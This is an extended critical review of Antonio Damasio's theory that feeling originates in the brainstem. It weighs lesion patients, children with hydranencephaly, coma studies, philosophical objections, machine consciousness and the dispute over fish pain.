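The best-known rival location for feeling is the front of the insula. Craig, in *How do you feel — now?* (2009), argued that human awareness depends on it, mainly because it becomes active in many brain-imaging studies of feeling. It responds when people receive a painful injection of salt water into a muscle, with neighbouring spots for the arm and the leg. It also responds when they see a loved one in pain or feel that they are controlling their own hand.

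Damasio's group had found something similar in 2000. They scanned the brains of 41 healthy people who relived sadness, happiness, anger or fear by recalling events from their own lives. The feelings changed activity in the insula and other parts of the cortex that map the body, and in nuclei of the upper brainstem. This fits the idea that feeling an emotion involves mapping the body. But the scans averaged blood flow over about a minute, so they could not show whether the brainstem or the cortex responded first, and imaging cannot show whether either region is necessary for feeling.

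A patient known as B provided a better test. Herpes simplex encephalitis had destroyed his insula on both sides. *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) reports that all aspects of his feelings were intact. *Expanding Simulation Models of Emotional Understanding* lists hunger, thirst, pain, itch, tickle, pleasure, happiness, sadness, irritation and compassion among these feelings, and reports that his behavior matched them. If the insula were the only source of feeling, he should have felt none of them.

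Damasio and his co-authors concluded that feelings arise first below the cortex and that the cortex then repeats them and connects them with decisions and imagination. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because B had lost his insula but still had the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices, which also map the body. The biologist Brian Key, who thinks that pain requires a cortex, raised this objection. Damasio and Damasio (2016), in *Pain and other feelings in animals*, granted that these areas might have contributed to B's pain but doubted that they could explain feelings such as malaise and well-being, which people do not locate in a particular part of the body. Their doubt is reasonable, but other parts of the cortex, such as the cingulate, also receive body signals.

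Patient R had lost more of his brain to the same infection, which in 1980 left him with about 10 per cent of his insula and 1 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex. He had also lost much of the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the hippocampus. His brainstem, his thalamus and most of the cortex at the back of his brain were intact.

Philippi and colleagues tested R's sense of self. An experimenter put black eye shadow on his nose while pretending to brush something off. Fifteen minutes later R looked in a mirror, wiped it away and wondered aloud how it had got there. He picked himself out in every photograph that included him, but recognised himself in only half of them when the experimenters cropped them to just his face. Asked whether he was aware that the interviewer was aware, he replied, "I'm aware that you're aware that I'm aware." He was also more ticklish when someone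 else tickled him than when he tickled himself, as healthy people are.

Craig objected that the surviving patches of insula might still be working. Philippi and colleagues answered that scans showed the patches were abnormal and largely disconnected from the rest of the brain. B's case also weakens the objection, since his insula was completely gone. Other regions might also have taken over the insula's role in the decades after the illness. But R's caregivers recalled that he had seemed self-aware within two weeks of it, and the researchers added that if other regions could take over, the insula was not strictly necessary.

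One result from R is awkward for Damasio's theory. In an earlier experiment, the group gave him isoproterenol, a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder, and he could report the change. When they also numbed his skin, he could no longer report his heartbeat, though healthy people still could. The numbing probably blocked a second route, by which the pounding of the heart against the chest reaches the somatosensory cortex. His intact brainstem should still have received signals from his heart, but these were not enough for him to report a sensation. Perhaps he felt something he could not report, or perhaps a heartbeat is too unlike thirst or pain to test the theory. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests that some body sensations need a cortical map.

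The evidence from pain is mixed. Damasio and Damasio argue that the unpleasantness of a feeling probably originates before its signals reach the cortex. Yet in *pain asymbolia*, cortical damage seems to remove the unpleasantness of pain. According to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, the roughly 30 patients on record can typically tell that something is painful but hardly mind it. Many of them had damage to the insula together with the secondary somatosensory area and nearby parietal cortex. By contrast, *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that a patient, evidently R, put his hands into very cold water four times. He found it as unpleasant as other people do and pulled his hand away.

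The two findings are compatible if the unpleasantness of pain can depend on several cortical areas, and R had kept enough of them. They are also compatible with Damasio's view if the unpleasantness first arises in the brainstem and asymbolia stops that feeling from affecting the patient's judgement and behaviour. The cases of B and R can't settle the question, because both patients still had most of their cortex.

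### Children with almost no cortex

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing parts of the cortex under only local anaesthetic, talking to the patient throughout. Merker reports that in some 750 operations, removing even large areas never interrupted a patient's consciousness, although patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information. Penfield and Jasper concluded that a system in the upper brainstem coordinates both hemispheres and is essential for consciousness, but they denied that it could work without the cortex. Each of their patients kept much of the cortex, so the operations show that no single large part of it is indispensable for consciousness.

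Children with hydranencephaly come much closer to having no cortex. In this rare condition, a stroke or other injury before birth usually destroys most of both hemispheres, and fluid fills the space, but the brainstem is generally intact. Many doctors classify these children as vegetative.

Merker thought this was wrong. In 2003 he joined an internet group for families of children with hydranencephaly and read more than 26,000 of its messages. The next year he spent a week with five of the families and filmed the children, who were between ten months and five years old. They smiled and laughed, and they fussed, cried or arched their backs when something displeased them. They preferred familiar voices, toys and tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked a switch to start a favourite toy. Four children whom Alan Shewmon and colleagues had examined in 1999 also met the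 ordinary neurological criteria for consciousness.

The condition rarely destroys all of the cortex, so the remnants might explain this behaviour, but Merker gives good reason to doubt it. These children usually hear better than they see, even though the cortex for hearing seldom survives and some of the cortex for vision often does. Their hearing therefore probably depends on the brainstem. He attributes their poor sight to damage to the optic nerves, which share a blood supply with the lost tissue.

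Damasio's own definitions also make the children's behaviour hard to interpret. He counts a smile, a cry and an arched back as parts of an emotion, which can occur without a feeling. The children therefore clearly have emotions in his sense, but showing that they feel them takes a further argument. A child who works a switch for a toy has learned something, but some learning takes place without awareness.

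Merker also mentions that these children have absence seizures. Their parents notice when a child goes blank ("she is off talking with the angels") and when she returns. He takes this as strong evidence that the children are conscious, since a child can lose consciousness only if she has it. But a seizure might also interrupt responses that involve no feeling, and a parent would see the same change.

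His observations also have weaknesses. He chose which 1,200 messages to keep, the parents who wrote them knew and loved the children, and he had no comparison group. Researchers could get better evidence by filming the children's responses to familiar and unfamiliar voices and having people rate the films without knowing which voice each child heard. This would show what the children respond to, but not whether they feel anything. However, most people rely on the same signs to judge that a healthy six-month-old is happy or in pain, and a sceptic has to explain why those signs are good enough for that baby but not for these children.

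### When the cortex fails

The *vegetative state* is the strongest evidence that feeling depends on the cortex. Patients in this state still sleep and wake, so important parts of their brainstem must be working, yet they show no sign of experience. According to *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, the usual causes are a lack of oxygen, which kills much of the cortex, and a violent blow, which tears the fibres connecting the cortex with the rest of the brain. Damage to the thalamus is also common. If a working brainstem were enough for feeling, many of these patients should feel something.

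In that paper, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his colleagues accept the implication and argue that raw feelings such as pain may survive in some of them. Merker instead says that massive damage to the cortex inevitably disrupts brainstem systems that normally receive signals from it, so the vegetative state does not show what an undisturbed brainstem can do. Both replies are possible, but together they protect the theory from the evidence, because its supporters can accept a vegetative patient as either conscious or unconscious.

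The age at which the damage occurs may also matter. A child with hydranencephaly has a brainstem that developed without much cortex, while most vegetative patients lost their cortex after the two had worked together for years. Merker thinks the children's behaviour requires no special reorganisation, since mammals still behave purposefully after experimenters remove their cortex. If he is wrong, the children show what a human brainstem can learn to do without much cortex, but adults may still depend on the cortex for every feeling.

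### Damasio's claim about his own patients

Damasio holds that only brainstem injuries abolish consciousness. As support, he told Nautilus in 2026 that his group had studied many patients who had completely lost consciousness, and that "every single one" had damage to the brainstem "as opposed to the cerebral cortex".

He did not identify the patients. If they include those in the 2003 study, the pattern partly reflects how they were chosen, because that study included only people with brainstem strokes. A fair test has to include people regardless of which part of the brain was injured.

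One such test supports him. Zhang, White and colleagues, in *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025), analysed 476 people with strokes, of whom 52 were comatose. Even extensive strokes in the cortex did not cause a coma unless the patient also had damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus. This need for damage to both is hard to reconcile with the 2003 study, in which injuries confined to the upper pons were enough.

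Damage to the thalamus alone does not seem to be enough to cause a coma or stupor. *Thalamic strokes that severely impair arousal extend into the brainstem* (2018) reports that every patient in a coma or stupor had damage reaching the brainstem, and that no stroke limited to the thalamus caused either condition. A Finnish study, *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, identified nine patients with a coma or stupor after strokes involving the thalamus. Five recovered after doctors treated the blocked artery. In the other four, the damage extended into the brainstem.

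Strokes do not allow a fair comparison between the brainstem and the cortex, though. A blocked artery usually harms one side of the cortex, and people can remain conscious with a single hemisphere. In the narrow brainstem, a stroke of a centimetre or two can destroy the critical nuclei on both sides. A comparable injury to the cortex would disable both hemispheres at once, as a long lack of oxygen can. MedLink's *Coma due to primary brainstem and diencephalic lesions*, a clinical reference, lists simultaneous, widespread damage to both hemispheres and damage to the upper brainstem as causes of coma.

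Other studies also found loss of consciousness after damage to the cortex. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (Snider, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 people with cortical injuries who had been unconscious for a prolonged period, 91 who had been unconscious briefly and 64 who had not lost consciousness. No single place in the cortex distinguished the groups, but the injuries that caused unconsciousness tended to be in areas whose activity normally falls when activity in the back of the brainstem rises, and vice versa. This suggests that cortical injuries can disturb the same circuit as brainstem injuries.

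The figures in *Early consciousness disorder in acute ischemic stroke* look even worse for Damasio. Of the patients with disturbed consciousness soon after a stroke, 62 per cent had a massive infarct (a large area of dead tissue) in the cerebrum, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Only 8 per cent had damage in the pons and 5.5 per cent in the midbrain. But about a third of all the patients were classed as having disturbed consciousness, so that group must include many who were only drowsy or confused. Damasio accepts that cortical damage impairs consciousness. A large infarct can also swell and press on the brainstem.

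Damasio's statement may well be true of his own patients, and it holds fairly well for strokes. But it is wrong as a general rule, at least by the signs doctors use, because widespread damage to the cortex can leave a person with no detectable consciousness. Damasio could reply that a lack of oxygen often injures the brainstem too, or that vegetative patients still have feelings. He would need evidence from the patients themselves for either reply.

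Two other claims that Damasio made to Nautilus go too far. He said that brainstem damage ends consciousness "once and forever", but *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, a 2025 review, describes animals that began to recover from a coma that researchers had caused by destroying part of the tegmentum. He also said that a patient with such damage can still have a mind that belongs to nobody. This follows from his theory, but he could not have observed it, because a comatose patient gives no sign of having a mind.

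### Solms and the current debate

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, goes further than Damasio. He and Panksepp argue in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012) that feelings generated below the cortex were the original form of consciousness, and that perception and thought became conscious by building on them. Freud placed the drives in an unconscious "id" and awareness in the "ego", but Solms and Panksepp think consciousness begins in the id.

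They quote an interview with a patient that Damasio had presented at a congress, and say that the infection had totally destroyed the patient's insula. They acknowledge that the case counts only against Craig's theory, and not against the view that some other part of the cortex produces consciousness. The patient's answers match those that Philippi and colleagues print as R's, including a joke about a brain transplant when the interviewer suggests that his mind belongs to someone else. R still had a tenth of his insula, so the interview is weaker evidence than those who quoted it thought.

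Damasio bases feeling on maps of the body, whereas Solms ties it more directly to arousal. In Solms's view, the activity by which the brainstem wakes the cortex is itself felt. The stroke studies could not separate the nuclei that map the body from those that maintain wakefulness, but his view does not require that separation. However, vegetative patients, who do wake up, are harder for Solms to explain than for Damasio, who can say that waking and feeling depend on different nuclei.

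Cottier describes reports that at least one biotechnology company hopes to grow human clones without a conscious brain, to supply replacement bodies. The clones would have no cortex, so they would feel nothing if experience comes only from the cortex. But if Merker, Damasio or Solms is right, they might be able to suffer.

Recent research has not found a single seat of consciousness below the cortex either. According to the 2025 review of brainstem injury, coma usually results from several injuries across a network that includes the midbrain, pons and thalamus. In the same year, Singer and Damasio still expect to find "self-maps in the brainstem", but they base this on the physiology of interoceptive nerves, not on studies of new patients.

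A more decisive experiment would be to wake the cortex by another route. Suppose doctors could stimulate the thalamus of a patient whose parabrachial nucleus was destroyed, and the patient woke up and could talk. Pain signals that bypass the brainstem could still reach the insula. If the patient felt pain normally and found it unpleasant, the lost nucleus could not have been the source of that feeling. If the patient could see and talk but felt no pain, Damasio's view would gain some support, but the injury might instead have cut the fibres that carry pain signals to the cortex.

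## Whether the theory explains experience

If new studies confirmed that thirst and pain first arise in the upper brainstem, scientists would know where these feelings begin, but they could still ask why the activity there feels like anything. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised versions of this question in their reviews of Damasio's 2010 book *Self Comes to Mind*. His later work answers some of their complaints better than others.

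### A self that is conscious already

Searle, writing in The New York Review of Books, uses "consciousness" for any state with a quality that exists only while somebody experiences it, such as a pain in the thigh. He thinks science can study such states. A pain is subjective because it exists only for the person who has it, but unlike a preference for Van Gogh over Gauguin, it is not a matter of opinion. There are facts about who is in pain and why. But to explain consciousness, a theory has to begin with processes that are not conscious and show how they produce experience.

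In the 2010 book, Damasio argues that an unconscious mind becomes conscious when a self joins it. Searle asks whether this self is already conscious. If it isn't, Damasio has not explained why joining one unconscious process to another should produce experience. If it is, he has explained consciousness by assuming it. Searle thinks the book implies that the self is already conscious, since Damasio builds it from "primordial feelings", and a feeling that nobody experiences is hard to imagine.

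This is a serious problem for the 2010 version. Damasio's current theory avoids the circularity because it no longer uses a self to explain why feelings are conscious. But it then relies entirely on the mixing of body and nervous system to explain this, and that mixing also happens in regulation that nobody feels.

Searle also doubts that the brain's maps amount to a mind. When someone looks at a tree, her retina carries an image of it, but she does not experience that image. It is only a stage in seeing the tree, and Searle thinks many brain maps are like this. In his view, an unconscious state counts as mental if the brain can produce it in conscious form, as when a sleeping man still believes that Washington was the first president. By this standard, a patient who could never regain consciousness would have brain activity but no mind, whereas Damasio says such a patient can have a mind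 that belongs to nobody. If "mind" is used in Damasio's sense, his account of how the brain makes maps explains less about experience than the word suggests.

Searle agrees that people normally experience their thoughts and perceptions as their own, but he thinks consciousness produces this sense of self, rather than the other way around. That is why, in his view, people can lose it in some abnormal states while remaining conscious. Psychedelic drugs seem to provide examples. When Nautilus asked Damasio about people who report *more* consciousness as their sense of a united self dissolves, he replied that the drugs give them knowledge about the world, "but that's not consciousness". This may be a fair answer to the claim that they are more conscious, but it doesn't explain how they can have any experience at all while the sense of being one individual fades. Damasio could say that they still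 have bodily feelings, which preserve a simpler kind of ownership that they don't notice.

### Experience with little sense of self

Ned Block (2010), in *What Was I Thinking?*, his New York Times review of the same book, distinguishes experience, such as the taste of chocolate, from reflecting on oneself, which he calls *self-consciousness*. He thinks many animals have experience but perhaps only humans have self-consciousness. He also describes a minimal self that only combines information from the senses and controls action, which even fish and lizards have. Block finds it plausible, as Damasio argues, that a creature without a minimal self would be unconscious, but he says Damasio then concludes that experience requires a much richer self that reflects and deliberates.

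Dreams are Block's best counterexample. They can be vivid even though the dreamer is asleep and hardly reflects. In the 2010 book, Damasio called them "mind processes unassisted by consciousness", which Block and Searle both reject. Searle adds that dreams are a total exception to the rule that consciousness requires wakefulness, where Damasio had called them a "partial exception". The current theory could handle dreams better, since signals from the body continue during sleep and might still produce feelings, but Damasio would then have to give up wakefulness as a requirement.

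Block's second example comes from the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Steven Laureys, who studied patients diagnosed as vegetative. They asked one patient to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home, and her brain activity matched that of healthy people doing the same. Another patient answered five out of six yes-or-no questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, by using one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no. Damasio responded that mental processes can occur without consciousness. Block thinks Damasio was protecting his theory, because the patients showed no clear sign of self-consciousness.

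The evidence that these patients were conscious seems good, since they had to understand the instructions, remember them and act on them. But this evidence does not separate experience from self-consciousness as well as dreams do, because a man who answers questions about his own father is using knowledge of his own life. Damasio could have accepted these patients as conscious without changing his theory.

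Block also describes an experiment by Rafi Malach. One group of people looked at pictures and judged whether their emotional reactions were positive, negative or neutral. Another group had to decide very quickly whether each picture showed, for example, an animal. The second group rated their self-awareness as low, and the brain circuits that people use to examine their own reactions were less active than usual, although they obviously saw the pictures. The experiment shows that people can see without reflecting on themselves, but not that they can see without any bodily feeling, which would contradict Damasio's present theory.

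Damasio had also said from the start that the self need not be prominent. In *The Hint Half Guessed*, his review of the 1999 book, Metzinger reports Damasio's view that the self's presence is often "subtle and implicit". Block's criticism therefore applies mainly to the 2010 definition of consciousness, which requires knowledge of one's own existence and surroundings. Searle objected to the same definition because his dog Gilbert is plainly conscious but does not obviously know that he exists. Block is right if Damasio means more than that a hungry dog's hunger feels like the dog's own. If Damasio means only that, much of the disagreement disappears.

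### Who is hungry, and what is fear about?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused many brain scientists, including Damasio, of committing a "mereological fallacy" when they describe the mind, by crediting a part with something that only the whole can do. A man's brain makes it possible for him to be hungry, see his lunch and decide to eat it, but the brain itself is not hungry and sees nothing. Damasio can usually rephrase his claims to meet this objection, and his recent papers mostly attribute feelings to the organism. But rephrasing would not explain experience, since one can still ask why the whole man feels his hunger.

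Their objection to his account of emotional feelings is more damaging. A student who dreads an exam is afraid of the exam, not of her churning stomach, and she need not notice her stomach to discover that the exam worries her. If the feeling of fear were just the perception of a bodily change, it would be about her body. Damasio's 2003 definition partly answers this by including thoughts on themes that match the emotion, and those thoughts can be about the exam. But they then explain much of what he, like William James, explained by the body. The objection is weaker against his theory of consciousness, because hunger and thirst are about the state of the body.

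### The hard problem

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the wider question its usual name, the *hard problem*, in 1995. Scientists may explain how a person's brain detects that her blood is too salty, holds her attention on water and makes her reach for a glass. Chalmers asks why she also feels thirsty, since she might have done the same things with no inner life. Even a complete account of what each nerve does would seem to leave that question open.

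In his 2021 book, as Lundh quotes it, Damasio replies that asking why processes "in the brain" produce experience is "the wrong question", since the rest of the body contributes too. This may be a useful correction to theories that consider only the brain, but Chalmers could add the body to his question. If it is puzzling that nerve cells produce a feeling of hunger, it is still puzzling when the stomach helps produce it.

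Damasio also objects that the hard problem discourages research. He told Nautilus in 2022 that the problem was "a hard obstruction" and had helped popularize panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. He said that science had gradually solved other mysteries and that he saw no reason why consciousness should be different. This argument gives researchers a reason to keep working, but it does not explain feeling.

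In the same conversation, Anil Seth agreed that the hard problem gets in the way of progress. He proposes to work on what he calls the "real problem", explaining why a particular pattern of brain activity goes with a particular experience. He hopes the mystery will dissolve as scientists explain the properties of consciousness one by one. This approach suits Damasio's work well, because the body's slow, graded signals could help explain why malaise is diffuse and lasting while the sound of a latch is brief and sharp, even if they do not explain why either is an experience.

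Mark Solms offers a bolder reply in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*. He grants that one can reasonably ask why the brain does not process sights without any inner feel, but he thinks it is perverse to ask the same about feelings, because an unfelt feeling makes no sense. He is right about what the word "feeling" means, but if one describes the same event as increased activity in certain brainstem cells, one can still sensibly ask why that activity is a feeling.

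Lundh suggests that feelings might emerge from the interaction of nerves and body chemistry somewhat as water emerges from hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists can explain from the structure of water molecules why water is liquid at room temperature, but nobody can yet explain from the properties of bare nerve fibres why hunger feels as it does.

Reviewers of *Feeling & Knowing* (2021) disagreed about how much it had achieved. Publishers Weekly judged that Damasio had offered a credible theory in response to the hard problem, while Undark's reviewer found some of his concepts nebulous and wanted more real-life examples. Lundh found no clear answer to how an organism comes to identify its experiences as its own. The 2026 book argues mainly that people must be conscious of feelings such as hunger to act on them. Cooperman is persuaded and presents this argument as common sense.

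### Could an unfelt hunger do the same job?

Damasio's most direct answer to the hard problem is that homeostatic feelings are conscious "or they would not be of any value to us", as he told Nautilus in 2022. Singer and Damasio argue in the same way. The reasoning seems to be that an internal need has to change what an animal does in the outside world, that it can do this only if the animal knows about the need, and that knowing about it in this way is feeling it.

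The second step is false as it stands. A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charger when its battery runs low, and few people think it feels tired. Damasio and Damasio themselves say that bacteria sense their surroundings and respond so well that they look "not only smart but well informed", yet are not conscious. On Damasio's account, a covert somatic marker can also keep the shopkeeper from calling her friend about the boatyard without her noticing the marker. If an unnoticed signal can influence a decision as complicated as an investment, it is hard to see why thirst would have to be conscious to send someone to a tap.

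Seth made a similar point in 2022, suggesting that the brain could regulate the body and guide behaviour unconsciously. Damasio answered by distinguishing feelings from emotions, and said he did not think unconscious emotions were possible. That denial makes his position harder to defend, because a covert marker closely resembles an unconscious emotion, and in 1999 he had held that the basic mechanisms of emotion do not require consciousness.

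Damasio can still reconcile his claims about feelings and covert markers. A covert marker has not become a feeling, so all feelings can be conscious even though some markers work unnoticed. But he has to give up the claim that *only* feelings can guide behaviour. He could say instead that unfelt signals can trigger fixed responses or bias a choice between options a person is already considering, while feelings let them work out something new. Damasio and Damasio come close to this when they write that feelings make possible "life regulated by choice and deliberation".

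Singer and Damasio's example of an infection fits this weaker version. The body fights infection without help from feeling, but a woman who feels ill may also cancel a journey, ask a neighbour to shop for her and stay away from her elderly father. Her discomfort grows with the severity of the illness and keeps her attention until she recovers. No reflex could produce all these responses, so she plausibly needs the information about her illness in a form she can combine with everything else she knows.

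Researchers could test the weaker claim to some extent. They could make two groups equally short of water and let one group rinse their mouths with cold water, which should dull their thirst without adding water to their blood. Everyone could then pay now for a drink that would arrive in an hour. If both groups' kidneys saved water equally well but the thirstier people paid more, thirst would seem to matter for planning and not for automatic regulation. However, rinsing also changes the signals that reach the brain, so the experiment could not show whether people plan better because they feel thirst or because the brain has more information about the body.

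The argument from function therefore explains why information about the body should be widely available in the brain, but not why having that information should feel like something.

### Three rival theories

According to *global workspace theory*, consciousness consists of information being available to the systems for memory, speech and planning all at once, which happens when the brain broadcasts it. A supporter could accept everything Damasio says about the usefulness of hunger and still hold that hunger becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it. Damasio thinks hunger is conscious before the cortex does anything with it.

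In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, as Block (2009) describes it in *Theories of Consciousness*, a system's level of consciousness depends on how many possible states it has and how tightly its parts work together. This fits the loss of consciousness in a seizure, when the number of possible states falls sharply. Damasio attributes the same loss to the absence of a self, which he thinks integration cannot supply.

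According to *higher-order theories*, a state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Damasio's 1999 theory, with its second map, resembled these. A higher-order theorist would say that a man who doesn't notice his hunger during an argument is not conscious of being hungry. Damasio would have agreed in 1999, but now he would have to say either that the man feels hungry without attending to it or that he does not feel hungry yet.

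Singer and Damasio accept that these theories help explain the richness of human experience, but believe that even a highly integrated system needs homeostatic feelings as an anchor. They state this as a conviction and do not argue for it against each theory. In a passage that Closer to Truth quotes, Damasio describes the disagreement as one between a "cognitive path", which begins with sight, memory and reasoning and makes consciousness a late product of evolution, and an "affect path", which begins with feeling and makes consciousness much older.

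The theories also disagree about what consciousness could be made of. Block calls the global workspace and integrated information theories "functionalist" because they define consciousness by an abstract structure and leave out the brain's biological details. Damasio considers some of those details essential, such as bare nerve fibres and chemicals leaking from the blood. The label "functionalist" fits integrated information theory less well now, since Tononi has joined Seth and Block in arguing that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious.

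### Seeing a lamp without a feeling body

Seth told Damasio that the most interesting experiments would test the theories against one another. The most useful one here would separate bodily feeling from the rest of consciousness. If they could, researchers would silence a woman's brainstem maps of her body for a few minutes, along with any other maps that might supply homeostatic feelings, and show her a lamp while keeping her cortex awake. In the opposite condition, her brainstem would map her hunger normally but could not pass the signal to her cortex.

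| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Body maps silent, cortex awake: does she see the lamp? | Body maps active, no signal to the cortex: does she feel hungry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damasio's | It is a homeostatic feeling or combines with one | No, though her brain may respond to it | Yes |
| Global workspace | The brain broadcasts it widely | Yes | No |
| Integrated information | It belongs to a system with many possible states and tightly connected parts | Yes | Perhaps, if the brainstem is integrated enough by itself |
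| Higher-order | The brain represents itself as being in that state | Yes | No |

Only the first condition is likely to give a clear answer, because a woman whose brainstem could not send signals about her hunger to her cortex could not report being hungry. If the woman in the first condition said she saw the lamp but felt no comfort, tiredness or sense of having a body, Damasio would be wrong that all consciousness depends on feeling, even if the experiment also showed that feeling comes from the brainstem. This result would not help decide between the other three theories, because all of them allow for it.

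Damasio's theory would gain support if she stared blankly or handled the lamp like the man with the coffee cup, but researchers would need to check that signals from the lamp still spread widely through her cortex and that its parts still worked together. If so, the result would also count against the global workspace and integrated information theories. The experiment is not yet practical in people, since the brainstem nuclei that map the body lie next to those that keep the cortex awake.

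### Machines with something to lose

Damasio's theory implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine conscious. In "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials fitted with sensors. Such a robot would have to keep its own body within safe limits, so it would have a reason to care what happened to it, and the signals about its condition might work somewhat like feelings. Singer and Damasio say that today's AI imitates perception, reasoning and language but not the slow, graded signalling of interoception, which digital computers can approximate only very inefficiently. They mention "memristive" hardware, which retains traces of earlier signals, as a step towards such signalling. In 2026 Damasio told Nautilus that a robot could develop consciousness, "but not like our consciousness",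 because people are born, grow, decline and die, while a robot can only be switched off or smashed. According to Infobae's *El neurocientífico que desafió a Descartes* (2026), his new book takes a stricter view, that no machine without hunger, pain or metabolism could truly feel.

Vulnerability cannot be enough for feeling by Damasio's own standards, since a bacterium can starve and he denies that it feels anything. His two main arguments lead to different conclusions about Man's robot. If the robot made new plans to protect its damaged body, the argument from function would suggest that it had feelings, but the other argument would suggest that it did not, since it would have no living nerves and flesh to mix. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026, *Nature*) would not accept its behaviour as evidence, because they distinguish intelligence sharply from consciousness. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious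 by default?*, objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes any ability of an AI that cognitive scientists can measure. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees with them about current systems but considers their claim about future ones a stretch. Damasio's remarks to Nautilus are closer to Mitchell's position, though he has not said what would show that a machine had developed its own, different kind of consciousness.

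## Which animals feel, on this account

Unlike Man's robot, a trout has a living body and a brainstem that receives signals from it. If feeling begins in the brainstem, as Damasio holds, a trout may feel something even though it has nothing like a human cortex.

1. Human feelings such as pain and malaise depend on structures below the cortex, especially the upper brainstem nuclei.
2. Those structures can produce a simple feeling without the cortex.
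3. Other vertebrates have similar structures.
4. So the lack of a human-like cortex does not show that an animal cannot feel.
5. Similar structures probably do similar work, so other vertebrates do feel.

Steps 1 and 3 are fairly safe. Step 2 is an inference from patients such as B, who kept his feelings after losing his insula, and from children born with almost no cortex. This step matters most, because the brainstem may be necessary for feeling without being its source. If human feeling needs both the brainstem and the cortex, then a trout's lack of a cortex is a good reason to doubt that it feels.

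Step 4 removes one reason to deny that an animal feels, but it leaves open whether the animal does. Step 5 is a further inference, by analogy, so someone can accept the first four steps and reject it. Damasio has defended both conclusions at different times.

### The dispute over fish pain

In *Why fish do not feel pain*, the Australian neurobiologist Brian Key (2016) argued from the principle that structure determines function. Vertebrates from fish to humans, for example, smell with small clusters of connections in the front of the brain, turn towards what they see with a layered midbrain region called the optic tectum, and swim or walk with rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord. Key proposed to find the part of the human brain responsible for pain, list the features that let it produce pain, and check whether fish have them.

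He thought human pain arises in the cortex. People whose spinal cord has been severed feel no pain below the injury, which he took as a sign that pain signals must reach the cortex, and electrical stimulation of certain cortical areas can cause pain. He thought the cortex makes pain conscious by amplifying signals and spreading them among its regions. Fish lack the cell layout, local circuits and long-range connections needed to do this, so he concluded that they cannot feel pain. He did not think their behaviour could show otherwise, because a rodent whose spinal cord is cut off from its brain can still learn to hold its leg where it will not get an electric shock.

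According to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), a review of the debate, 83 per cent of 43 responses from scientists and philosophers took no firm position on whether fish feel pain. Damasio and Damasio's *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals* (2016) was one of these undecided responses. The Damasios had never studied feelings in fish and granted that fish may not feel pain, but they objected to Key's account of *human* pain, particularly his treatment of the brainstem nuclei as mere relays to the cortex.

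Their first objection concerns valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness that distinguishes a feeling. They could not see how amplifying and spreading a signal would make it unpleasant, since a brain could also amplify and spread the signal from seeing a white wall. They think the unpleasantness of pain comes from the blood, the body's nerves, and nuclei below the cortex. This is a good objection, though Key could answer that the lower structures mark a signal as bad and that nobody feels the badness until the signal reaches the cortex.

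They also saw no reason why stimulating the cortex should show that *only* the cortex produces pain. The stimulated areas connect to the rest of the brain, so the pain might arise elsewhere.

They agreed with Key that a fish may pull away from something harmful without feeling pain. But they thought that some experience might have accompanied such withdrawals during evolution, even if it did not cause them, and that this need not have required a mature cortex. This shows only that fish might feel pain. An experience that did not cause the withdrawal is also hard to reconcile with Damasio's view that feelings must be conscious to be useful, unless it helped the animal in some other way, such as learning to avoid the place where it was hurt.

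The Damasios' last objection drew on patients, including B and people with damage to the thalamus. Key had cited cases in which thalamic damage abolished pain. The Damasios replied that these were a minority, and that most people with such damage still feel pain or feel it more intensely. Shriver (2016) added that Key applied a double standard. Key doubted the studies of patients who still felt pain after losing the insula on both sides, but relied on older reports of patients who seemed not to mind pain, all of whom had damage on only one side. Key's best point about the newer patients still stands, which is that they had kept other parts of the cortex that might produce pain.

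### Key's replies

In *Going beyond just-so stories*, Key (2016) answered the first group of commentators, which did not include the Damasios. He said critics had misread him. He considered the features he had listed necessary but not sufficient for pain, and had not claimed that only humans have them.

This clarification weakens the Damasios' case. They had argued against the idea that pain depends *exclusively* on the cortex, but the brainstem could contribute a great deal to pain and the cortex could still be necessary. To refute Key, they would need a person or animal that feels pain without the features on his list. Patient B does not qualify, and although the children with hydranencephaly may, the Damasios did not mention them in their commentary.

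Key also said that the circuitry mattered, not the cortex as such. Birds have no layered cortex, yet he thought they had some of the features he required. When a songbird sings, the brain areas that control its movements send signals to its hearing areas, which helps it distinguish its own sounds from other sounds. The same signalling occurs when a mouse or a monkey calls. He granted that such studies do not show whether the bird is conscious of its song.

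Several commentators had suggested that fish might feel pain in some other part of the brain, much as jet engines and propellers both move aircraft. Key complained that they treated brain regions as "black boxes". He argued that anyone who thinks a fish's brainstem does what the human cortex does should identify the circuit and explain how it works. In two later replies he argued that the number of his critics did not settle the question and that the burden of proof lay with those who believe in fish pain. He compared their hypothesis to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting in space, which nobody is obliged to disprove. Merker, whose work on children without a cortex suggests that the brainstem can support feeling, replied that Key had dismissed substantive criticisms, and called Key's theory "a ramshackle structure gaping with holes".

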